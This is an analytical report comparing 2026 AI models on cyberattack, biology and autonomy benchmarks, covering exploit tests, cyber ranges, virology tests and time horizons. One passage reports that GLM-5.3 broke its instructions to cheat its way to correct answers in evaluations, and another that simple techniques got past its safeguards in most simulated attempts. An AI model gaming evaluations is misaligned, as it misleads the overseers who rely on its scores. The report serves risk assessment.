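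The verdicts from Z.ai and Anthropic can be reconciled by specifying which Mythos model GLM-5.3 is being compared with. Z.ai's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3, 54.4%, is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July, which agrees with Anthropic's finding that those two models are nearly level. It is far below the 78.0% credited to the newer Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the best American model of April 2026, but by August that model was no longer the best.

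Other outside testers also found GLM-5.3 stronger than earlier open models. Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment of 17 September that ranked it as the most capable open-weight model on cyber. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular recorded successes by GLM-5.3 in multi-stage attacks and none by GLM-5.2. In separate evaluations, however, GLM-5.3 broke its instructions in order to get correct answers. Such cheating can inflate a capability score. Z.ai says it guarded against cheating by blocking web access, apart from a few essential sites, and by removing files that might have revealed the answers on CyberGym.

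### Who gained from which verdict

Z.ai had an interest in a high score. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and, according to CAISI, planned a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money. It also presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. Baptista and Chen reported the company's argument that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai's interest in a high score is a reason to be wary of its narrow win on CyberGym, but it makes the ExploitBench result more believable, because the company had nothing to gain from publishing a score more than 20 points below its rivals'.

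Anthropic's interests were mixed. It sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, and it had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders on the grounds that other developers would soon match it. Its finding that an open rival had now done so supported that decision. It also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude, which supported the decision too. However, the comparison also required Anthropic to admit that a competitor had nearly matched a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview instead of Mythos 5 made GLM-5.3 look closer to the frontier and therefore more alarming.

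OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had a similar commercial stake when he warned in August that open models with near-leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". DeepLearning.AI suggested that such warnings might overstate the threat, and cited Kimi K3's failure to achieve arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench. But GLM-5.3, which had the same index score as Kimi K3, was considerably better at writing exploits, so Kimi K3's failure was little reassurance about GLM-5.3.

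Lambert, who has defended the release of open models, raised a different objection. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and Blanco reports that Lambert took this as weakening the case for banning open models. That is a reasonable point about harm so far, but it is weaker evidence about capability, because attackers rarely disclose which tools they use and an attack may come to light long after it begins.

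### Kimi K3.1 Pro and deliberately reduced skill

In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in which it may have deliberately separated overall ability from cyber skill. The model scored 55 on a harder version of the Intelligence Index than July's. Willison noted that it beat Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53, and trailed only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. No open-weight model had ranked so high against the leading closed models before.

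At the same time, Moonshot announced that it had cut the model's offensive cyber capabilities (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company measured how well the model could write working exploits and reduced that ability before releasing the weights. If the reduction was large enough, Kimi K3.1 Pro could be better than Kimi K3 at nearly everything in the index but worse at attacking computers. Its second place would then be very weak evidence of its hacking skill.

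When Moonshot made the announcement, only its own staff could check this. The company had promised to release the weights by 4 November, and Maier pointed out that outsiders couldn't verify any of its figures until then. As of early December 2026, neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a test of the model. Moonshot also had a reason to describe its model as safe, since it was about to release the weights while concern about AI-assisted hacking was growing.

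Even an accurate measurement of Kimi K3.1 Pro's reduced skill might not hold for long. The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and GLM-5.3 is an example of how much a model's exploit skill can rise with more training on the same base model. Someone with the weights, enough computing power and suitable practice tasks could try to restore the skill Moonshot removed. Removing a skill may last longer than refusal training, which AISI says people with the weights can often easily undo, but confirming that for Kimi K3.1 Pro would require a test that includes attempts to retrain it.

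## Why cyber capability has no single ranking

Writing exploits, the skill Moonshot says it reduced in Kimi K3.1 Pro, is only one part of a cyber attack, and the better of two models at one part can be the worse at another. In July 2026 CAISI published scores for two American models released in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the capture-the-flag challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. But on ExploitBench, which gives the model a known flaw to exploit, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%.

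Anyone who merges these results into one cyber score has to choose a weight, *w*, for the capture-the-flag test. The two models tie when

70.5*w* + 40.7(1 − *w*) = 65.6*w* + 57.2(1 − *w*)

which gives *w* ≈ 0.77. GPT-5.5 comes first if the challenges make up more than 77% of the score, and Mythos Preview comes first if they make up less.

### The parts of an attack

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw (vulnerability discovery) from exploiting it (exploit development). For example, someone might discover a vulnerability by noticing that a program copies a user's input into memory without checking its length. To develop an exploit, they would then have to work out exactly which input will corrupt the memory so that the program runs the attacker's commands.

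Capture-the-flag challenges usually require both, but on a small scale and with a planted flaw. A cyber range also requires moving through a network. ExploitGym, like ExploitBench, focuses on exploits. According to Anthropic, researchers at UC Berkeley and three other institutions built ExploitGym from 898 flaws that developers had already patched, with contributions from security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

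Discovery is the hardest part to test because nobody has a list of the flaws that remain in real software. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* addresses this by giving the model a real system, such as a phone or a database, and a goal, such as reading a protected file. Irregular plants no flaw and suggests no route, but it hides a string that the model can obtain only by reaching the goal. Because makers patch these systems, Irregular compares models only on the same version of the test, run at the same time. Some challenges use old software with a known flaw, and Irregular marks these separately because they measure exploitation rather than discovery.

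### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 leads on the capture-the-flag test by 4.9 points, or about 14 of 285 challenges. CAISI gives each score a standard error of just under three points, so the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 3.9 points (√(2.8² + 2.7²)). Two equally good models would differ by 4.9 points or more about one time in five. The lead could therefore be luck, although the comparison is probably a little more precise than this calculation assumes because both models attempted the same challenges.

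Mythos Preview's 16.5-point lead on ExploitBench is more than ten times its standard error, but all 41 flaws in the benchmark are in one browser component, so the lead may not extend to other software. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview also improved greatly on ExploitGym, which includes flaws in the Linux kernel and in ordinary programs, and concluded that the model was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

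Mythos Preview also did better than GPT-5.5 in long attacks, though each model made few attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Two equally reliable models given ten attempts each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around the computers that control industrial equipment, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

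AISI's shorter tasks didn't distinguish Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. Six of these tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the token limit.

Epoch AI traces some of the early disagreement about these models to such saturated tests, on which GPT-5.5 looked equal to Mythos Preview. Another cause was that two versions of Mythos Preview shared a name. Some early results came from an internal checkpoint, saved before Anthropic finished training the model. That version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skill. Anthropic gave its selected partners a stronger version on 7 April.

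AISI also tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the older one completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, as GPT-5.5 later did, and never completed "Cooling Tower". Depending on the checkpoint, people could therefore cite AISI as evidence either that the two models were level or that Mythos Preview was well ahead.

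### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI measured the size of the advance by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an early version of its cyber index and comparing the new models with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, which would have reached its score around November 2026 instead of April. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

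These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and from 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. The intervals overlap, but an error in the trend line would shift both estimates in the same direction, so the models' order is more certain than the overlap suggests.

The benchmarks mostly test exploits, so the seven-month figure describes exploitation much better than discovery. In June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at how many flaws 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded. The number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just as Anthropic's partners began to use Mythos Preview.

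That looks like strong evidence of a jump in discovery, but spending on the search also jumped. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much use. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw in code someone has already picked out is easier than finding it in a large program.

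Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is a better test because its maintainers had reportedly already searched its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and it may have had few flaws left after so much auditing, so this result doesn't rule out a large advance elsewhere.

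Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been good at it too. Its clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Its skill at exploits partly explains the fewer false alarms, because a model can confirm that a suspected flaw is real by building a working exploit for it.

### Short tasks and long attacks

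AISI's July 2026 study of open-weight models shows how much a model's lag can depend on the length of the test. The study used 70 narrow tasks covering skills such as attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Of these tasks, 18 suit technical people with little security experience, 25 suit people with one to three years of it, 19 suit those with three to ten years, and eight require more. AISI then compared the models' average progress through "The Last Ones" over ten attempts.

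| Model | Narrow tasks | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, from nearly seven months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, from five months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, from seven months earlier |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, so its average over the 70 tasks was not hiding a weakness on the hardest ones. The average could have hidden one, since the eight expert tasks contribute at most 11 percentage points to it.

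DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on the range, compared with five months on the narrow tasks. Seven months is a minimum because the comparison is with Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the cyber frontier even when Anthropic released it.

A long attack can magnify a small difference in reliability between models. Suppose that a model completes each step of a 32-step attack with probability *q*, that the steps are independent, and that one failure ends the attempt. The model then completes the whole attack with probability *q*³². Two models that succeed at 98% and 95% of steps would look almost the same on single steps, but the first would finish about 52% of its attempts and the second about 19%.

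Real attempts are less simple, because a model can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI cautions that a model may stall like this either because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't plan and keep track of long tasks. If the model continued easily when started just beyond the obstacle, a missing skill would be the more likely explanation.

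The same problem arose when Mythos Preview's older checkpoint failed the "Cooling Tower" range. AISI found that it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer parts of the range, so the failure doesn't show how well it could attack industrial equipment. AISI has only a few ranges, so it treats comparisons based on them as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks.

### CyScenarioBench across American developers

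Most developers don't publish results on the same cyber tests. One exception is CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the scores from different companies are comparable. Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none.

Gemini 3 Pro's zero mostly reflects its age. It topped Arena's text board when Google released it in November 2025, but no publicly tested model had succeeded on CyScenarioBench by then. Muse Spark's zero is more informative about its developer, because Meta released it in April 2026, the same month Mythos Preview appeared. Opus 4.8 is newer than Mythos Preview but scored lower, so age doesn't explain the difference between Anthropic's own models.

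The overall ranking put Anthropic's models in the right order for cyber capability but gave little indication of how far apart they were. On the July Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, scored three points higher than Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis considered comparable to Opus 4.8. That small difference in score accompanied a success rate more than twice as high in multi-stage attacks.

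OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one index point behind Fable 5 that month and scored within two points of Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it completed 27% of its CyScenarioBench runs, almost ten percentage points fewer than Mythos 5. The test has only about ten scenarios, so the result of a single one could account for the whole difference.

### GPT-6 Astra and the newest results

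OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. It scored almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on the index but had very different cyber results. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular and AISI.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, September 2026 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| ExploitGym (exploits for known flaws) | 30.3% | 42.4% |
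| FrontierCyber (attacks on real systems) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage attacks) | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular's short evasion tasks | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy (AISI's hardest range) | No successes | Success in all 11 completed runs |

The improvement was uneven even within cyber. GPT-6 Astra more than doubled its predecessor's results on FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench but was no better at evading detection. An attacker who needs to stay hidden would have gained less from the new model than its other results suggest.

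The September index was insensitive to progress in several fields, including cyber. OpenAI's score barely changed from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, even though the new model improved at more than hacking. Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, where Sol had scored 22.4%, and it also improved greatly at office automation.

OpenAI's table also shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leading GPT-6 Astra on the index, 65.7 to 61.2, but trailing it on ExploitGym, 30.4% to 42.4%. OpenAI had a commercial interest in that comparison and ran its own model without the usual safeguards. If the Claude score came from the public version, part of the ExploitGym difference reflects Anthropic's safeguards. The index lead disappeared on the harder version that Artificial Analysis used in October, where both models scored 53.

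GPT-6 Astra's results also depended on the age of the flaws. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, but only 39% on a version that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws from public reports during training, but the newer ones may also have been harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't measure memorisation alone. ExploitGym's makers estimated that only 60–70% of its flaws allow the outcome that counts as success. If that applies to OpenAI's run, the model's full ExploitGym score of 42.4% is about two thirds of the achievable maximum.

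FrontierCyber's difficulty levels are only predictions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges that Irregular had labelled easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. A "hard" label is weak evidence that a solved challenge was hard, so the total solved is more useful than the results by level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite".

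AISI's newest result, from 1 December, covers only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a range AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models that solved it formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its success rate doesn't distinguish it from GPT-6 Astra, but it was faster, with a median run of 15.4 hours compared with 42.6.

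AISI says it expects to test other companies' models. Until it does, the range can show how quickly OpenAI's models have improved but not whether they are ahead of Anthropic's or Google's. As of early December, neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a cyber result for Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

### What happens when a consultancy averages the skills

The American consultancy Booz Allen has tried to produce a single ranking anyway. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduced its Cyber Weapon Index, which averages two scores, one for finding flaws in compiled software and one for how far a model gets through an attack on a live network. The attack score comes from the network's own logs, so a model can't gain points by falsely claiming success. Claude Mythos led the 18 models in the first edition, with 74 for finding flaws and 86 for attack.

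An average score hides which skills a model is good at. In its October edition, Booz Allen ranked GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that people can run on their own computers, seventh of 30 models. Its attack score was 70, well above the previous Chinese best of 47 and not far below the American best of 86. American models kept a clear lead in finding flaws. A company worried about intruders in its network would care more about the model's attack score than its overall rank.

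Refusals also affect the ranking. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks when Booz Allen tested them without special access from their developers. Their attack results therefore reflect safeguards, and the models might still help someone find a flaw.

Claude Opus 5 took first place in October and set a new high for finding flaws in real software. But in OpenAI's table, Opus 5 solved only 12.5% of the tasks on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%. These results are hard to reconcile because finding flaws in compiled software normally takes a good deal of reverse engineering. Claude may have refused many of OpenAI's tasks, or the two tests may use different parts of the skill. Until someone runs both tests under the same conditions, neither result is a safe basis for ranking Anthropic and OpenAI at this kind of work.

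### Choosing a test for the question

The right cyber measure depends on the decision it informs. When a software company publishes a patch, for example, it also shows attackers where the flaw was. The faster a model can turn that information into an exploit, the sooner customers must install the patch, so ExploitBench matters more to the company than a cyber range does.

| Question | Suitable tests | Main weakness |
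|---|---|---|
| How soon after a patch could attackers exploit the flaw? | ExploitBench, ExploitGym | Models may have learned about older flaws in training |
| Can a model find flaws that nobody knows about? | FrontierCyber, Booz Allen's score for finding flaws | Results on changing software are hard to compare over time |
| Can it take over a weakly defended network by itself? | "The Last Ones", CyScenarioBench | Few scenarios and few attempts |
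| Can it do so against stronger security? | Zero Energy | AISI has published results only for OpenAI's models |
| Has a smaller or older model reached a given level of skill? | Capture-the-flag challenges, AISI's narrow tasks | The leading models are too close to the maximum |

OpenAI's GPT-6 models have the strongest results in these tests for exploits and long attacks, but most of the tests have not been run on their closest rivals. Attackers can also use one model to find a flaw and another to exploit it, so a model with a low average score may still supply a skill the attackers lack.

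## Comparing developers on biology and autonomy

Developers are harder to compare on biology and autonomy than on cyberattack capabilities, because evaluators have seldom run the same test on several companies' newest models. Most public biology results come from written questions, and the widest recent comparison leaves out closed models. In 2025, METR used time horizons to measure several companies' models on one autonomy scale, but the figures it published up to May 2026 have large gaps.

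### What the biology benchmarks test

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biology tests that eight AI companies had reported by June 2025. Three public benchmarks came up most often:

- WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that Ren and colleagues used, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry.
- LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model could assist a biologist. Its multiple-choice questions cover reading figures, working with DNA sequences and spotting errors in laboratory protocols.
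- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, asks how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Many questions include images, and virologists wrote them so that a web search wouldn't supply the answer.

WMDP and LAB-Bench were already largely saturated, but VCT still left room for higher scores. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialities.

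Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative about weapons risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. VCT targets tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks leave out and people usually learn in the lab. WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz, possibly because its makers wanted to test methods for making models forget hazardous facts. LAB-Bench's protocol questions contain deliberate errors, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

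Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between general capability and hazardous biology knowledge. They measured that knowledge with WMDP, so the correlation is weaker evidence about practical skill than about textbook knowledge.

Although a low score on any of these tests is reassuring, a high score is ambiguous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that models' scores can be inflated when questions resemble their training data. It also warns that a drop in a model's WMDP score doesn't prove that its developer has removed the dangerous knowledge.

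The companies' other tests hardly overlapped. Anthropic reported ten biology evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini, but outsiders couldn't tell how o4-mini would have done on Anthropic's tests. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk.

### GPT-5.5 and the models that refused to answer

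In April 2026 SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The later version scored 52.0% on VCT, the highest result SecureBio had recorded, and refused no questions. It outscored every human expert who had taken the test, which only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before.

SecureBio also used three text-only tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory methods, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with pathogens that worry biosecurity experts, and World-Class Biology (WCB) covers knowledge that only a few specialists have.

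On MBCT and HPCT, the models' ranking depends on how the scorer treats refusals. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of MBCT and more than 90% of HPCT, and GPT-5.4 refused 35% of HPCT. On the HPCT questions they answered, both models did better than GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing.

If *f* is the share of questions that a model refuses and *a* is its accuracy on the rest, then counting refusals as wrong answers gives

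score = (1 − *f*) × *a*

If refusals counted as errors, GPT-5.4 could score at most 65% on HPCT, because it answered only 65% of the questions. It would almost certainly fall below GPT-5.5's 64.7%, and Opus 4 would fall below 10%. On WCB, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% on the questions they answered, compared with 53.2% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 each refused about 16% of the questions, so the same rule would lower their scores to about 48% and 47% and put GPT-5.5 ahead.

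Refusals should count as failures if the aim is to measure what a member of the public could get from these models, but should be excluded if the aim is to estimate what the models could do without safeguards. Excluding them means each model is scored on a different set of questions, and a model that refuses the hardest ones will score higher. If HPCT had about 100 questions in April, as it did in July, Opus 4's score comes from fewer than ten of them.

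SecureBio's assessment shows two further problems with counting refusals. GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused 23% of its attempts at one computer-based design task, but usually still submitted a partly correct answer. The comparison with GPT-5.4 was also uneven, because SecureBio's refusal figures for GPT-5.4 included the effect of its safety filters, while OpenAI had switched off the filter on GPT-5.5.

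Refusal rates also change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous biology requests rose by almost 30% in three months, because Google had added a filter. Tests run three months apart could therefore give different results for a model with the same name.

RAND, an American research organisation, had similar trouble when it compared seven open and closed models on choosing and operating specialised biology software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that many models scored close to 80% on matching software to a simple function. The leading closed models often declined the questions that involved some risk, so RAND couldn't rank them on the most relevant part of the test.

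### What CAISI measured on GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 includes biology results that could be mistaken for a capability comparison. CAISI put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2 and to several American models with their public safeguards on, and recorded how often each model complied and what share of the relevant keywords appeared in the answer. CAISI states that the benchmark "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy".

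An answer could score well by using all the right terms, even if its instructions would never work. A model that knew far more but refused to answer would score close to zero. GLM-5.2's fuller and more frequent answers are therefore evidence of weaker safeguards, not greater biological skill.

### Open-weight models on one virology test

The widest recent comparison of biological knowledge comes from Reflection AI, which released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open-weight models on the 107 VCT questions that don't need images. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

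| Developer | Model | Released | Score on VCT's text questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 56.4% |
| Reflection AI | Beam | November 2026 | 52% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 52% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 50.5% |
| *Expert virologists* | | | *21.1%* |

Kimi K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index and ExploitBench, but it trailed by about six points here. It scored 50.5%, the same as Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of up to five points, so GLM-5.2's lead over Kimi K3 could be due to chance.

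The report's ranking implies that GLM-5.3 scored below 52%, at least four points less than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Yet GLM-5.3 was well ahead of GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index and on exploit tests. The further training that produced GLM-5.3 seems to have made it much better at hacking but not at virology. It may also have refused more questions, which this test counts as wrong answers.

The same score on different versions of VCT can reflect different levels of ability. Beam scored 52% on the text questions and GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full test, which includes images, so these results don't show that the two models are equally good at virology.

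The three text-only tests allow a rough comparison between GPT-5.5 and the open-weight models. The last column gives SecureBio's reference score for human experts, most of whom answered only questions in their own field.

| Test | GPT-5.5, tested by SecureBio | Kimi K3, tested by Reflection AI | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (routine methods) | 56.2% | 59.3% | 33% |
| HPCT (dangerous pathogens) | 64.7% | 60% | 31% |
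| WCB (rare expert knowledge) | 53.2% | 47.9% | 14% |

Kimi K3 was slightly ahead on one test and slightly behind on two. Artificial Analysis had called the two models comparable overall, so the composite index was a fair guide to their biological knowledge. Differences of a few points mean little, because SecureBio and Reflection AI ran the models separately, may have used different editions of HPCT, and graded WCB differently.

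HPCT also hardly separates the best open-weight models. Beam came first with 61%, GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%, and Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max each scored 60%. WCB separates them better. Kimi K3 led Qwen 3.8 Max by more than four points and GLM-5.3 by more than ten, although GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored the same on the August Intelligence Index.

Neither set of results includes GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, so they can't show which leading American developer is ahead in biology now, or how far behind the open-weight models are.

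### Whether AI helps people in the laboratory

A test score matters for biological risk only if the model's knowledge helps a person do something. Researchers measure this help, often called uplift, by giving some people a model and others only the internet.

AI has large effects on beginners' written work in biology. AISI found that it multiplied beginners' odds of writing a workable protocol by 4.7. Similarly, in a study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners without it. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the models did better alone than the beginners did with their help, so the beginners didn't get the full benefit of the models' abilities.

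Anthropic's 2026 trial suggests that specialists benefit too. Biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 for plans they wrote with AI and 0.37 for plans they wrote with the internet alone. None of the plans was fully workable.

Trials of physical laboratory work have found much smaller effects. In the 153-person trial that CSIS cited, by Hong and colleagues (2026), beginners with mid-2025 models did an estimated 1.4 times as well across the tasks as those with only the internet. The 95% interval ran from about 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered success somewhat or more than doubled it. An earlier trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference on a routine exercise, but it had only ten participants. In both trials, wrong answers from the models sometimes slowed participants down, and many lacked basic bench skills.

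High VCT scores didn't lead to a clear benefit in these trials. According to *RefusalBench* (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on VCT questions in their own specialities, and other leading models outperformed 61% to 89%. The trials' results may not hold for the better models of late 2026, and they don't cover experienced biologists, who could use good advice better and notice bad advice sooner.

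Ranking models by how much they help people would require a trial that assigns people to different models. Reflection AI ran a small one before releasing Beam. Twenty people without scientific training, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous historical virus. An expert graded the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work.

Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6 points and Beam users averaged 0.4. Nearly all of that difference came from one Kimi K3 user, who scored 56. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model gives beginners material help. The many zeros support that conclusion for a five-hour exercise, but the trial had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure how much either model helped.

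The trial also can't show whether a model's test rank predicts how much it helps people. Beam was 1.6 points ahead of Kimi K3 on virology questions and about ten points behind on MBCT and WCB, so whichever model helped more in the trial, at least one test would have ranked it higher. A reliable answer needs far more people. If one model enabled 20% of beginners to succeed and another enabled 30%, a trial would need about 290 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until someone runs a trial of that size, a developer's place on a biology benchmark is evidence of what its model knows, but only weak evidence of how much the model would help an attacker.

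### How METR computes a time horizon

Autonomy has a better common measure than biology does, METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the curve that METR fits to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(*β* × log₂(*h* / *t*))

Here *t* is how long a skilled person takes on the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch uses for benchmark scores. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the model's chance of success is 50%. The slope *β* sets how sharply that chance falls each time the task doubles in length.

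GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it would succeed four times out of five, was only 25 minutes. The curve through those two points has a slope of about 0.56 and predicts that GPT-5 would complete 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones.

Time horizon describes software work much better than autonomy in general. METR found in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that capabilities vary greatly between kinds of task, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Models also do worse on messy tasks without a clear, automatic test of success. Two developers' models could have equal horizons for software but quite different ones for, say, running a business or managing a laboratory.

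### Time horizons by developer in 2025

In June 2025 METR published an evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models and concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had about the same autonomous capability as leading models from late 2024. DeepSeek-R1-0528, released in May 2025, had a horizon of 31 minutes, compared with 29 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, had a horizon of five minutes, similar to the original GPT-4 from March 2023.

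METR spent about one workday per model on elicitation, less than it had spent on some earlier models, so it may have underestimated the Chinese models. Its intervals are also wide, and the one for DeepSeek-R1-0528 (13 to 64 minutes) overlaps the one for o3 (46 to 169 minutes).

The gap looked smaller in preference ratings. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's figures put the best Chinese model five Arena points behind the best American one, close to a tie. METR estimated a time horizon of 27 minutes for DeepSeek-R1, released in January, half the 54 minutes it estimated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February.

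Results for other companies followed that summer. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed METR's figures for GPT-5, Grok 4, o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Developer | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | about 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June preview) | 39 minutes |
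| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 31 minutes |

Google's results differ most clearly from the public rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on Arena in April 2025, but METR found that a slightly later version had a time horizon less than half as long as o3's. According to the forum post, the model had never been outstanding at SWE-bench, the software repair test, so a coding benchmark would have been a better guide to its time horizon than its Arena rank.

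The mismatch was smaller by the end of the year. Gemini 3 Pro, which topped Arena's text board in November 2025, had a horizon of just under four hours on METR's updated task suite. That matched OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and was about an hour and 20 minutes shorter than Claude Opus 4.5's horizon. Google had gone from less than half of the best rival's horizon to about three quarters.

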